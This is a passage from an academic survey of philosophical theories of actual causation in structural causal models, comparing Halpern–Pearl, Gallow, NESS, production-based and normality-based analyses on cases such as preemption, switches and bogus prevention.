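Halpern avoids this result by adding a variable for each position, which is 1 if at least two switches are in it. But with three switches and three positions, at least two switches match exactly when at least one position is empty, so we can also describe the lamp in terms of empty positions. If the lamp worked by detecting empty positions, the first switch would seem to matter, because it leaves position 0 empty. Replacing Halpern's variables with variables for empty positions makes the first switch a cause. The verdict therefore depends on which of two equivalent descriptions we build into the model.

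Halpern calls these "structuring" variables and allows that they may correspond to nothing physical in the circuit, but he holds that including a variable commits us to the possibility of intervening on it. If the circuit contains a detector for empty positions that we could disconnect, there is a fact about which model is better. Otherwise, the choice seems to reflect only how the modeller thinks about the lamp. The 2015 definition reduces the problem because it gives the expected verdict on Weslake's original lamp without extra variables. With the other two switches frozen at −1, the lamp stays on wherever we put the first.

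Hall raised a more general objection, which Halpern turns into a story about an election survey. Alice finds out which party Betty prefers, David does the same for Edward, and a clerk records both answers. David's report has no effect on what the clerk records for Betty. Suppose we replace the variable for Alice's report with one for whether the two reports agree. This loses no information, since we can work out Alice's report from David's report and whether they agree. Yet in the new equations the record for Betty depends on David's report, so David's report becomes a cause of it. Hall called this result "plainly silly", and thought it was no less silly if causal claims are always relative to a model.

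Halpern replies that it is silly only because Hall has a particular situation in mind. Suppose instead that nobody talks to Betty. A friend knows only that Betty and Edward prefer the same party, and the clerk combines this with David's report to work out Betty's preference. David's report then seems to be a cause of the record for Betty. The two sets of variables suit different stories, and which set to use depends on how the clerk got the information.

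On this view, disputes about causes should be disputes about the model. People who disagree can ask which variables represent the case properly, and poor choices have consequences that we can check. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a careless camper who will go camping in early June unless there is a fire in May, and whose campfire will burn down the forest if he goes. If we use one variable with three values, for no fire, a fire in May and a fire in June, the equations imply that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month, which gets the order of events backwards. Separate variables for May and June avoid the mistake. Halpern and Hitchcock think debating the choice of variables is more productive than asking whether a delayed fire is the same fire.

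That defence works if checks like these leave only models that give the same verdict about the cause. If several good models remain and their verdicts differ, the verdict is relative to the model. In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald argues that every analysis in terms of causal models implies a kind of relativism, on which causation is a relation between a cause, an effect and something else. "Assassin caused the death" would then be incomplete, just as "the station is on the left" is.

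### Rules for choosing a model

Philosophers call a model "apt" if it is suitable for reading off claims about actual causation. According to McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, they have worked mainly on how to read off such claims and less on what makes a model apt. Still, they have proposed several rules for aptness.

- **Different variables should represent distinct events.** Halpern and Hitchcock use the example of Martha, who says hello loudly. If we had one variable for her saying hello and another for her saying it loudly, we could set the first to 0 and the second to 1, which describes nothing possible.
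- **A variable needs enough values, and they must exclude one another.** If the only alternative to an order to march is silence, a model can't express the rule that soldiers obey the major when the sergeant gives a conflicting order. We need a third value for some other order.
- **The values should represent possibilities that we take seriously in the case at hand.** When we ask why Jones died just before his eightieth birthday, we normally compare his death with his living longer. Both outcomes presuppose that he was born. If he had not been born, neither value would apply, so a model with this variable can't make his birth a cause of his death.
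- **The model should represent the mechanisms at work.** Halpern recommends variables for them especially if more than one mechanism could produce the outcome, though he calls this a heuristic and not a general recipe.

We can't use the first three rules to choose a model of the assassins, because A, R and D already satisfy them. These variables represent distinct events, their values are exclusive, and we take all of them seriously. Only the rule about mechanisms gives us a reason to add B.

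McDonald proposes a further principle about the essential structure that an apt model needs, partly to avoid bringing norms into the analysis of causation. Many philosophers bring norms in when they find that models of very different cases have the same equations.

Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, proposes that models with different variables are equivalent only if they agree on all the "essential" causal information that their common variables can express. The word "essential" matters in the assassin case because the models with and without B give the same outcome for Victim under every setting of A and R, but different verdicts on whether Backup's readiness was a cause.

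### Adding more variables

If one extra variable can reverse a verdict, perhaps another can reverse it again. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a lawyer could reasonably object to a model whose verdict keeps changing as we add variables. If the verdict stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model we have reached.

Halpern later proved that the verdict can keep changing as more variables are added. He considered only extensions that preserve everything the old model implied about the results of setting its variables. The four-variable model extends the model with A, R and D in this way. A model in which Backup also hands Victim a second poisoned cup would not qualify, because it would change the results of setting the old variables.

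His construction works for any two unrelated events, such as a leaf falling in a distant forest and Victim's death. Let L be 1 if the leaf falls. At first, neither L nor D appears in the other's equation, so the leaf is not a cause. Then we add a variable X, whose actual value is 1, and change the equation for D so that Victim lives only if L and X are both 0. As long as X is 1, the leaf makes no difference, so the new model agrees with the old one. But under the contingency that X is 0, the death depends on the leaf. The 2005 definition therefore counts the leaf's fall as a cause.

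Next we add a variable Y, with Y = X, and change the equation for D again so that Victim lives only if L, X and Y are all 0, or if L is 1 and X and Y differ. Since Y normally equals X, the new model preserves everything the last one implied. For the death to depend on the leaf's fall, X and Y must now both be 0. But AC2(b) lets us return just one of them to its actual value of 1. X and Y then differ, and Victim lives even though the leaf falls, so the leaf's fall is no longer a cause. Adding another variable like X makes it a cause again, adding another like Y reverses that, and the verdict can alternate indefinitely.

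The construction still partly affects the 2015 definition. That definition never counts the leaf's fall as a cause by itself, since it doesn't let us hold X at 0. But when we first add X, changing L and X together saves Victim, so the leaf's fall becomes part of a joint cause. After we add Y, changing X alone saves Victim if we hold Y at 1, so the leaf's fall is no longer part of a cause.

Halpern calls the result "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters in practice. A child who learns that rocks break bottles by hitting them has found an important new variable, but few such discoveries remain. The variable X matters only if it takes an abnormal value. If it had mattered in ordinary circumstances, we would probably have noticed it already.

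To make this precise, he adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are and ignores contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. He also assumes that a situation is not as normal as the actual one if a new variable departs from the value its equation gives it in the actual context. Under these conditions, adding variables can stop a single event from counting as a cause, but it can never turn an event that isn't a cause into one. Joint causes are slightly less stable, since adding variables can make a combination of events a cause when it wasn't one before. But a combination that was a cause and stopped being one can't become a cause again.

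Halpern admits that the assumption about new variables is strong. Even with it, the theorem guarantees only one of the two verdicts we want in the backup case. If Backup's readiness is not a cause in the model with B, adding more variables can't make it one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that Assassin's poisoning will remain a cause.

### Gallow's model-invariant theory

Gallow wants a theory whose verdicts don't change when we remove inessential variables from a model. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow 2018), an early version of the theory he published in 2021, describes two kinds of inessential variable. One is a background condition we can take for granted, such as the oxygen in a room where someone strikes a match. The other is a mere intermediate step, such as the heating of the filament between flipping a switch and lighting a room. In either case, the equations left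 after removing the variable must still allow each remaining variable to take all of its values.

By this standard, the model with only A and D is incorrect, because D could never be 0. Gallow also rejects the model with A, R and D, because it represents the two assassins as affecting Victim independently, when Assassin's act also affects what Backup does. We may not remove B from the four-variable model, because it is not a mere intermediate step.

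But the Halpern–Pearl definitions still don't meet his requirement, as we can see by going back to the model of Lewis's chain, in which P represents the presence of Assassin's poison in the coffee and D = max(P, B). Backup's readiness is now a background condition, and if we take it for granted, B = 1 − A. This makes B a mere step between A and D, so we may remove it too:

P = A

D = max(P, 1 − A)

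If Assassin holds back, P is 0 and 1 − A is 1, so Victim dies. We can no longer freeze B, because it isn't in the model, and Victim would die whatever value we gave P. Neither definition now counts Assassin's poisoning as a cause, although we have removed only variables that Gallow considers inessential.

Gallow solves this by looking at one equation at a time. In the equation for D, P is 1 and A is 1. If we change P to 0 and leave A alone, D becomes 0, so the death depends locally on the poison in the coffee. The poison in turn depends on Assassin. Gallow joins these steps into a chain, much as Lewis did in 1973, but he excludes some chains so that the boulder does not count as a cause of the hiker's survival. Some of his restrictions distinguish default states, such as Backup's doing nothing, from deviant ones, such as a poisoning. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual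 Accounts*, Andreas and Günther, who defend a rival analysis, regard Gallow's published theory as its strongest competitor.

Gallow (2023) gives a counterexample to the 2021 theory in *How to Trace a Causal Process*. Two players win a million dollars if their switches match, and otherwise the money burns. The switches start out mismatched. Fozzie flips his to match Harry's, and then Harry, who wants to see the money burn, flips his own. If Fozzie had done nothing, Harry would have done nothing either, and the money would still have burned. But on the 2021 theory, a causal chain runs from Fozzie's flip through Harry's to the fire, so Fozzie's flip counts as a cause.

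The new theory blocks this chain by requiring us to trace deviant consequences together. Both flips are deviant and both directly affect the outcome, so the chain reaches the burning only if changing both flips would change whether the burning happens, and it wouldn't. But we may leave out default consequences, which gives the right answer about backups. In Gallow's example, an MI6 agent gives poison to a president's chef, and a CIA agent who sees this abandons a plan to use explosives. We can trace a chain from the MI6 agent to the poisoned food to the president's death, leaving out the fact that the CIA agent did nothing. If we had to include that fact, the chain would stop before the death, because the president would have died in the explosion instead.

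Gallow says that adding variables to the model never overturns a claim about causation that his new theory implies. This preserves the verdict that Assassin's poisoning was a cause, while Halpern's theorem preserves the verdict that Backup's readiness was not. However, the two guarantees belong to different theories. Besides variables and equations, Halpern's theory needs a ranking of situations by normality, and Gallow's needs a distinction between default and deviant states.

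## Switches, and tests of sufficiency or production

Freezing a backup at its actual value gives the expected answer about Assassin, but a surprising one about switches. A switch is an event that selects which of two routes leads to an outcome that would occur either way. In Ned Hall's standard example, an engineer pulls a lever that sends an approaching train down the left-hand track instead of the right-hand one. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train reaches its destination either way. Beckers and Vennekens write in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* that most people would not call pulling the lever a cause of the arrival. Yet pulling it made the train take the left-hand track, and taking that track brought the train to its destination.

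Many philosophers therefore want a test that counts Assassin's poisoning, but not the lever, as a cause. This is difficult because the two cases are very similar.

### The lever and the poison

Let S be 1 if the engineer pulls the lever, T₁ be 1 if the train takes the left-hand track, T₂ be 1 if it takes the right-hand track, and E be 1 if it arrives:

T₁ = S

T₂ = 1 − S

E = max(T₁, T₂)

The engineer pulls the lever, so S and T₁ are 1, T₂ is 0 and E is 1. If we set S to 0, T₂ becomes 1 and the train still arrives, so pulling the lever fails the but-for test. But if we freeze T₂ at 0 and set S to 0, T₁ is also 0, and E is max(0, 0) = 0. The arrival depends on the lever under this contingency, so pulling the lever is a cause of the arrival under both Halpern–Pearl definitions. It is also a cause under Hitchcock's test, because the route through T₁ is active.

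In this contingency, a train reaches a fork and takes neither track. That is odd, but so is the contingency in which Backup, ready to kill, finds an unpoisoned cup and does not poison it.

We can make the likeness exact. T₁ only passes on the value of S, so we may leave it out and write E = max(S, T₂). In the assassins' story, we may take Backup's readiness for granted and leave out R. That gives these two models:

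| | Backup route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | T₂ = 1 − S | E = max(S, T₂) |
| Assassin | B = 1 − A | D = max(A, B) |

If we relabel S as A, T₂ as B and E as D, the lever's model becomes the model of Assassin, with the same actual values. Philosophers call such models isomorphic. A test that uses only equations and actual values must give the same result for isomorphic models, so if it counts the poisoning as a cause, it must also count the lever as one.

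Putting R back does not obviously help. *Actual Causation* (Andreas and Günther 2022) reports Hitchcock's objection that any real event has more than one influence. For instance, the right-hand track carries a train only if nothing blocks it. If G is 1 when that track is clear, then T₂ = (1 − S) × G, which has the same form as B = (1 − A) × R.

### Accepting or rejecting the lever

Halpern and Pearl accept the lever as a cause. In a passage that Beckers and Vennekens quote, they concede that it would not be one if every mechanism were sure to work. But they think causal models prove useful when something goes wrong, such as when a track malfunctions. Once we allow for that possibility, they see nothing very strange in calling the position of the switch a cause.

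Beckers and Vennekens reply that this cannot be the general reason for using contingencies. In the story of the two rocks, Billy's throw is accurate by stipulation, so there is no uncertainty about whether he might have missed. Yet Suzy's throw counts as a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition because of a contingency in which Billy's rock does not hit the bottle.

Lewis also has to count the lever as a cause of the arrival, in both his 1973 and 2000 accounts, because a chain leads from the lever through the left-hand track to the arrival. Yablo hoped to deny that the lever is a cause, since he thought it more natural to hold nothing fixed than to hold fixed that the other track stays empty. But to count a preempting event as a cause, he needed to hold the backup's inaction fixed. Andreas and Günther object that without a fuller account of naturalness, we can't tell why the two cases should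 differ.

Switches also raise a problem for Gallow's 2021 theory, on which causes pass on their deviancy (their departure from a default state). Paula normally crosses a mountain range through a tunnel. Today the tunnel is closed, so she drives over the pass. The closure is deviant, and on this theory it is a cause of her crossing the mountains, although it seems to have caused only her choice of road. If neither position of a switch is deviant, the theory instead yields too few causes, because the switch's position can't cause anything, not even the train's taking one track.

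A good reason to deny that pulling the lever caused the train's arrival is that leaving it alone would have contributed just as much. Pulling the lever also made no difference to whether the train arrived, but this is a weaker reason, because Assassin made no difference to whether Victim died. Carolina Sartorio has defended a principle that excludes cases like the lever: if an event caused an outcome, its absence would not also have caused that outcome. Andreas and Günther use this idea to distinguish switches from preemption. They point out that if Suzy had not thrown, her not throwing would not have helped to break the bottle.

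That is right about Suzy, since Billy throws anyway. But Backup poisons the coffee only if Assassin doesn't, so if Assassin had held back, that would have helped cause Victim's death. The principle that rules out the lever as a cause may therefore rule out Assassin's poisoning too.

### Sufficient conditions

A different approach is to ask what was enough for the outcome, instead of what would have happened without the cause. J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is typically an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for the outcome. He called this an INUS condition. Assassin's poisoning does not guarantee Victim's death by itself, but it does together with circumstances such as the size of the dose and the absence of an antidote. Those circumstances would not guarantee the death without the poisoning, so the poisoning is a necessary part of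 the combined condition. The combined condition is unnecessary because people also die in other ways.

Michael Strevens argued in 2007 that this account handles the standard cases of preemption without the amendments that counterfactual theories needed. We can see its appeal in how Andreas and Günther apply it to the major and the sergeant. The soldiers advance if the major orders it, or if the sergeant orders it and the major does not. The sergeant's order is sufficient only together with the major's silence, and the major was not silent. Similarly, Victim dies if Assassin poisons the coffee, or if Backup is ready and Assassin does not poison it. Assassin did poison it, so the condition that includes Backup's readiness was not met.

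Strevens's opponents hold that Mackie's account fails even in the standard cases, and the assassin case shows how it might. If Backup is ready (R), Victim dies whether or not Assassin acts (A). The clause about Assassin's holding back is therefore superfluous, and Mackie's account excludes superfluous parts. Without that clause, Backup's readiness is part of a sufficient condition that was met, so it counts as a cause. The formulas "A, or R and not A" and "A or R" are true in the same situations, but the verdict on Backup depends on which one we write down.

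Whether the lever counts as a cause also depends on which conditions we list. If we assume that both tracks are clear, the arrival is certain without the lever, so the lever is superfluous. But if we list the state of the tracks among the conditions, pulling the lever and a clear left-hand track are jointly sufficient for the arrival. Neither is sufficient alone, so the lever counts as a cause.

Richard Wright's NESS test, developed for tort law in 1985, is similar. It counts an event as a cause if the event was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, set out a version by Beckers that applies the test to one equation at a time and joins the steps into a chain. This version removes the ambiguity about Backup. In the equation D = max(A, B), A = 1 is enough to make D equal 1 whatever B is, so Assassin's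 poisoning caused the death. Backup's readiness could affect the death only through B, but B is 0 and R = 1 does nothing to make it 0, so no chain leads from Backup's readiness to the death.

The test gives these results without using any contingency. Unlike Halpern's 2015 definition, it also counts the lightning and the match as separate causes of the forest fire. But pulling the lever also passes the test, because it is enough to put the train on the left-hand track, and being on that track is enough for the train to arrive.

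In 2021 Beckers strengthened the test by requiring that the event's absence would not have led to the outcome along the same route. Lee and Bareinboim show that pulling the lever still passes, because not pulling it would have led to the arrival along the other track.

### Production

Hall argued in 2004 that we have two concepts of causation, dependence and production. In production, one event helps to bring about another through a chain of events. On this view, Assassin's poisoning produced Victim's death, although the death did not depend on it. Having two concepts would explain both our judgement about Assassin and the appeal of the but-for test.

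As Beckers and Vennekens explain, Hall allowed only events in these chains, not absences. He noticed that this makes production depend on how closely we look. Suppose a lamp lights only if the power is on and someone turns a key. Turning the key then helps to produce the light. Now suppose we look closer and find that the key works by stopping a relay from cutting the current. The chain from the key to the light now includes an absence (the relay doesn't cut the current), so turning the key no longer counts as producing the light, even though the lamp lights in exactly the same circumstances as before.

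A test of production also doesn't rule out pulling the lever as a cause of the train's arrival. The engineer pulls the lever, the train takes the left-hand track, and it arrives. This is a chain of events like the one from Assassin to the death. Hall later gave up the view that there are two concepts of causation.

Beckers and Vennekens try to combine dependence and production. They allow absences in chains of production, and they record when things happen, so a process that finishes too late cannot produce the outcome. They prove that an outcome depends on an event exactly when the event produces the outcome and the event's absence would have produced the outcome's absence. Their definition of causation keeps the first condition but weakens the second, requiring only that the event's absence would not have produced the same outcome, which is a version of Sartorio's principle.

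Under their definition, pulling the lever is not a cause of the arrival, because leaving it alone would also have produced the arrival, by way of the right-hand track. The definition works well when Backup gives Victim a slow poison at breakfast. Assassin's holding back would not have contributed to that poisoning, so Assassin's act caused the death. Backup's act did not cause it, because the poison had not yet taken effect when Victim died.

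In the original story, however, Assassin's holding back would have led Backup to poison the coffee and so produced Victim's death. The definition therefore implies that Assassin did not cause the death. This is the reverse of Lewis's 1973 theory, which could handle a Backup who waits but not one who acts at breakfast.

Beckers and Vennekens accept that switches and early preemption have the same structure. They think people judge them differently because some backups are more reliable than others. If Billy throws only when Suzy doesn't, he might miss, so the bottle might have survived without Suzy's throw, and her throw therefore counts as a cause. Likewise, if the right-hand track might have failed, pulling the lever was a cause of the arrival.

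Beckers and Vennekens find support in an example from Michael McDermott. A fielder catches a cricket ball that was heading for a solid brick wall with a window behind it. They argue that most people would not say the catch kept the window safe, and hardly anyone thinks a ball might go through a brick wall.

This may well be part of the explanation for the window, but it fits Assassin badly. If our judgement depended on Backup's reliability, we would be less inclined to blame the death on Assassin's poison the more reliable Backup was. If Backup never failed, we would conclude that neither assassin caused the death. But the story already stipulates that Backup would have succeeded, and we still firmly judge that Assassin caused the death.

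### Erasing the outcome

Andreas and Günther test for production in another way. They remove some information about the case until the equations no longer determine whether the outcome occurred, then check whether restoring the fact that the cause occurred implies that the outcome did too. This must still hold if we also set any of the variables to their actual values by intervention.

If we erase all the values in the four-variable model, the equations leave open whether Victim dies, because Victim lives if A and R are both 0. If we put back A = 1, D must be 1, so the poisoning passes the test. Putting back R = 1 also guarantees that Victim dies, since one assassin or the other will then act. But if we also set B to its actual value of 0, Victim dies only if Assassin acts, which is still open, so Backup's readiness fails the test.

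The lever fails the first step of the test because the equations for the train imply that it arrives whatever we erase, so its arrival is never open. But by the same reasoning, nothing else caused the arrival, not even the train's taking the left-hand track. This excludes too much, since Andreas and Günther themselves call taking that track a cause of the arrival in their later comparison with counterfactual accounts. If we leave R out of the assassins' model, Victim's death likewise becomes certain and, on this test, has no cause.

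They take up Hitchcock's point about real tracks by giving each track its own condition. Let H be 1 if the left-hand track is clear and G be 1 if the right-hand track is. The train's arrival is then no longer certain, and if we keep only H = 1, adding back S = 1 guarantees it. To avoid counting the lever as a cause, they add a requirement like Sartorio's: it must be impossible to erase information so that the outcome is left open but the *absence* of the cause would guarantee that outcome. If we keep only G = 1, not pulling the lever guarantees the arrival, so pulling it was not a cause.

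They think that conditions on both tracks restore a symmetry that preemption lacks. But Assassin's route to the death has conditions too. Let H now be 1 if Assassin's vial contains real poison and 0 if it contains a dud, so that

D = max(A × H, B)

Suppose we keep only the fact that Backup is ready. Victim could survive, because Assassin might pour in the dud and Backup, seeing this, might go home. If we add that Assassin holds back, Backup poisons the coffee and Victim certainly dies. Assassin's poisoning therefore fails the new requirement, just as the lever did. The definition separates Assassin from the lever only if we mention what the left-hand track needs and ignore what Assassin's poison needs. Without the new requirement, both Assassin and the lever would pass.

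In *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?*, Beckers criticises a related definition that Andreas and Günther published in 2021. To apply it, we erase information about the cause and the outcome, then check whether the absence of the cause would imply the absence of the outcome. Suppose we keep only the fact that Backup did not poison the coffee. If Assassin did not poison it either, Backup cannot have been ready. The definition therefore implies that Assassin's poisoning caused Backup to be ready. Beckers shows that the obvious repairs create new problems, and concludes that the definition cannot be fixed.

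His counterexample does not apply to the 2022 definition, because putting back A = 1 leaves open whether Backup was ready, so the definition does not count the poisoning as a cause of the readiness. His objection that inevitable events would have no causes still applies, as the train's arrival shows. In their later work, Andreas and Günther look for an active path from cause to outcome in a model that leaves open whether either occurred. They report that this "epochetic" analysis gives the expected verdicts on preemption and switches.

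### Restricting what we may hold fixed

In a May 2026 technical report from Columbia University's Causal AI Lab, Lee and Bareinboim also want to separate switches from preemption. They write that no existing definition does so, since Beckers and Vennekens reject both while Halpern and, in later work, Beckers accept both. This claim is too strong, because the 2022 definition separates them in the simpler models and so, according to Beckers, does one that Hall proposed in 2007.

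Their proposal returns to contingencies but restricts them. We may hold a variable fixed, at any value, only if changing the candidate cause would not have affected it. The outcome must then depend on the candidate cause, and no part of the combined change may be unnecessary. There must also be a path from the cause to the outcome on which every intermediate step changes and is itself a cause. Finally, the alternative to the cause must not meet these conditions for the same outcome.

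Pulling the lever affects both tracks, so we may not freeze either of them. The train would arrive even if the lever weren't pulled, so pulling it is not a cause of the arrival. In the two-rocks case, Suzy's throw affects whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, so we may not freeze that. But her throw doesn't affect whether Billy throws, so we may suppose that neither of them threw. The bottle then survives, and Suzy's throw passes the test. Billy's throw fails because his rock actually hits nothing and would also hit nothing if neither had thrown, so the step between his throw and the shattering doesn't change.

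Lee and Bareinboim discuss a backup who withdraws on seeing the main cause, as Backup does, and conclude that this case is "structurally a switch". In their model, the backup's readiness is an outside factor and the backup's action changes with the main cause, so there is nothing to hold fixed. They offer two ways to recover the usual verdict.

One option is to let the outcome variable record who brought about the outcome. In Victim's case, the variable would distinguish death from Assassin's poison from death from Backup's. The recorded outcome would then depend on Assassin, but only because our description of the death already includes who caused it. This is the same circularity that troubled defenders of fragile events.

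The other borrows a legal doctrine on which a voluntary intervening act breaks a causal chain. We treat Backup's decision as free, cut its connection to Assassin's act and fix it at its actual value. This amounts to freezing B at 0 after all, which the doctrine permits only for people's choices. If Backup were a machine that released poison whenever it detected a clean cup, Assassin would seem just as much the cause of the death, but the doctrine would no longer apply.

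A simpler remedy is to include Backup's readiness as a variable, R. Assassin's act does not affect R, so we may set R to 0. If A is also 0, Victim lives, and neither change alone would have saved Victim. The poisoning affects D directly, so there are no intermediate steps to check. Assassin's poisoning was therefore a cause. Holding back doesn't meet the same conditions, because switching from holding back to poisoning never saves Victim.

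But this remedy fails once the model also represents whether Assassin's vial contains real poison. Suppose Assassin holds back and Backup kills Victim. If Assassin had instead poured in a dud, Backup would have stood down and Victim would have lived. Under that contingency, the death depends on Assassin's holding back, so this alternative to poisoning now meets the conditions and the poisoning is disqualified. For the same reason, Lee and Bareinboim reject a switch with a separate condition for each route.

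### The same train on either track

Intuitively, one difference between the cases is that the engineer only chooses the track for a train that was already on its way, whereas Assassin supplies the poison that kills Victim. Suppose instead that a poisoned cup is already on its way to Victim, and Assassin only tells the waiter to take the left-hand staircase. We would not call that instruction a cause of the death.

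We could represent this with a variable T, for whether a train is coming, so that T₁ = T × S and T₂ = T × (1 − S). The 2022 definition then excludes the lever without any requirement like Sartorio's. The arrival is open only if we erase the fact that a train is coming, and restoring the lever's position doesn't restore that fact. But the problem returns if each track also needs to be clear. If we keep only the facts that a train is coming and that the left-hand track is clear, the arrival is open, and adding the fact that the lever was pulled settles it.

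The table below uses the four-variable model for the assassins and the original model for the lever. Its last column adds a condition to each main route (real poison for Assassin, a clear left-hand track for the lever) and also includes the condition on the backup route. With these conditions included and T₁ left out, the two stories have the same equations, so no test in the table can distinguish them. The verdicts for production with asymmetry assume the backup is certain to succeed.

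| Test | Assassin's poisoning | Backup's readiness | Lever | Assassin or lever, with conditions on both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2005 and 2015 | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Mackie's conditions | Cause | Disputed | Not a cause | Cause |
| NESS, one equation at a time | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
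| Hall's production | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Production with asymmetry | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Erasing the outcome, 2022 | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Productive actual causation, 2026 | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

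## Normality, and cases with the same equations but different verdicts

The lever case and the backup assassin case can be modeled with the same equations, yet many people call Assassin's poisoning a cause and deny that pulling the lever was one. Two stories about an antidote raise the same difficulty. These cases have led several philosophers to include an account of what is normal in their theories of causation.

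### Two stories about an antidote

Hitchcock presented one of the stories as a counterexample to his own test of active routes. Assistant is a junior bodyguard who wants a promotion, and his friend Buddy helps him fake a foiled assassination. Assistant puts a harmless antidote in Victim's coffee. Buddy checks that the antidote is there, then adds a poison that the antidote neutralises. Victim drinks the coffee and lives. If Assistant had not added the antidote, Buddy would not have added the poison.

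Many people deny that the antidote caused Victim to survive, since Victim was in danger only because the antidote was there. Hitchcock reports that others disagree and that many have no clear opinion.

Let C be 1 if Assistant adds the antidote, Q be 1 if the coffee stays free of poison, and V be 1 if Victim survives:

Q = 1 − C

V = max(C, Q)

In the story, C is 1, Q is 0 and V is 1. If we take Backup's readiness for granted, the assassins' equations are B = 1 − A and D = max(A, B), with A at 1, B at 0 and D at 1. The two models are isomorphic. If we freeze Q at 0, so that Buddy poisons the coffee whatever Assistant does, Victim survives only if the antidote is present. The antidote is therefore a cause of the survival by the active-route test and by both Halpern–Pearl definitions.

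The other story, which Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston, is known as "bogus prevention". Assassin has a lethal poison but decides against putting it in Victim's coffee. Bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote. Victim drinks the coffee and lives. Hardly anyone would say that the antidote saved Victim, who was never in danger.

C and Q are both 1 and neither affects the other, so we need only the equation V = max(C, Q). The case has the same structure as a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. Under the 2005 definition, we may suppose that Assassin did poison the coffee, in which case Victim's survival depends on the antidote. The antidote therefore counts as a cause of survival, just as the lightning counts as a cause of the fire. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote and the absence of poison form a joint cause, which is not much better.

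| Story | Equations | Actual values | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup assassin | B = 1 − A, D = max(A, B) | A = 1, B = 0, D = 1 | The poisoning caused the death |
| Two bodyguards | Q = 1 − C, V = max(C, Q) | C = 1, Q = 0, V = 1 | The antidote did not cause the survival |
| Forest fire | F = max(L, MD) | L = 1, MD = 1, F = 1 | The lightning caused the fire |
| Bogus prevention | V = max(C, Q) | C = 1, Q = 1, V = 1 | The antidote did not cause the survival |

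If these verdicts and models are right, no test that uses only equations and actual values can be correct. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. Someone who accepts all four verdicts must either reject one of the models or use further information about the stories.

### Self-contained networks

Hitchcock's 2007 solution uses the distinction between default and deviant values. The default value of a variable is the one we would expect if we knew of no intervening causes. People stay alive unless something kills them, so being alive is usually the default. But in the story of Jesus raising Lazarus, Lazarus is already dead, so the default is that he stays dead. For human behaviour, we tend to treat doing nothing as the default and acting as deviant.

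Leibniz held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. Hitchcock restricts this principle to deviant values. If all the variables that directly affect X have their default values, then X should have its default value too. When a model violates this principle, we assume that something outside the model explains why.

To apply the idea to a particular cause and effect, we take all the variables on any route between them, a set Hitchcock calls a network. We leave everything outside the network at its actual value. The network is self-contained if each variable in it takes a default value whenever all the network variables that directly affect it take default values. Hitchcock proposes that the but-for test is correct for self-contained networks.

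The network from Assassin's poisoning to the death is not self-contained, because if Assassin does nothing, Backup poisons the coffee, and nothing in the network explains this deviant behaviour. The proposal therefore doesn't settle the case, so we can return to the active-route test, under which the poisoning is a cause.

In the bodyguards' story, if Assistant does nothing, Buddy does nothing and Victim stays alive. All the variables keep their default values, so the network is self-contained and the but-for test applies. Victim would have survived without the antidote, so the antidote did not cause Victim's survival. According to Hitchcock, a real rescuer counters a threat that exists independently of the rescue, whereas Assistant's act "gives with one hand and takes away with the other".

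The proposal also separates the other two stories. In bogus prevention, with Assassin's restraint held fixed, Victim survives if Bodyguard does nothing, so the network is self-contained. The antidote fails the but-for test, so the proposal rules it out as a cause. In the forest fire, the match still burns the forest if the lightning doesn't strike, so the network from the lightning to the fire is not self-contained and the proposal doesn't rule out the lightning.

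An anonymous referee pointed out a case that the proposal seems to get wrong. Suppose the coffee really is poisoned and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralise the poison. The network from either antidote to Victim's survival is self-contained, because the other antidote keeps Victim alive. Neither antidote passes the but-for test, so the proposal implies that neither saved Victim. Hitchcock replies that we are less sure about this case than about the case of two poisoners. He also suggests that only the first antidote added neutralised the poison, and that a model with variables for the state of the coffee at different times would show this.

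Hitchcock doesn't claim that his principle holds without exception. He suggests that it and the active-route test may each capture part of how we think about causation, so people disagree when the two conflict. This fits the bodyguards' story, where the two conflict and people do disagree.

### Holding other things at their normal values

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Menzies proposed holding variables off the route at their most normal values when testing for dependence. People don't normally throw rocks at bottles, so if Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle together, we test Suzy's throw with Billy's set to 0, and Suzy's counts as a cause. People don't normally poison coffee either, so in bogus prevention we leave the coffee unpoisoned, and Victim survives with or without the antidote.

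This also gives the usual verdicts on Assassin and on the two bodyguards. Backup normally poisons nobody, and when B is 0, the death depends on Assassin. Buddy normally poisons nobody either, and when Q is 1, Victim doesn't need the antidote.

But the proposal needs a further restriction to exclude Backup's readiness as a cause. Assassin's poisoning is off the route from Backup's readiness to the death, and the most normal value of A is 0. If we set A to 0, Victim's death depends on whether Backup is ready. We could rule out this setting with Hitchcock's earlier condition that resetting a variable must not disturb the route under test. We can use normality to choose which values to try, but we still need the other conditions on contingencies.

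### Ranking possible situations

Halpern and Hitchcock keep the conditions of the 2005 definition and add a rule about the witness, the imagined situation in which cause and outcome are both absent. They call an assignment of values to all the variables a "world". An extended causal model is a causal model together with an ordering of its worlds by normality, where s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. The new rule adds one condition to AC2(a):

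witness ⪰ actual world

The rule reflects a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people more readily imagine undoing exceptional events than routine ones. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives the example of someone who leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late. We blame the traffic, even though leaving at 5:20 would also have avoided the delay.

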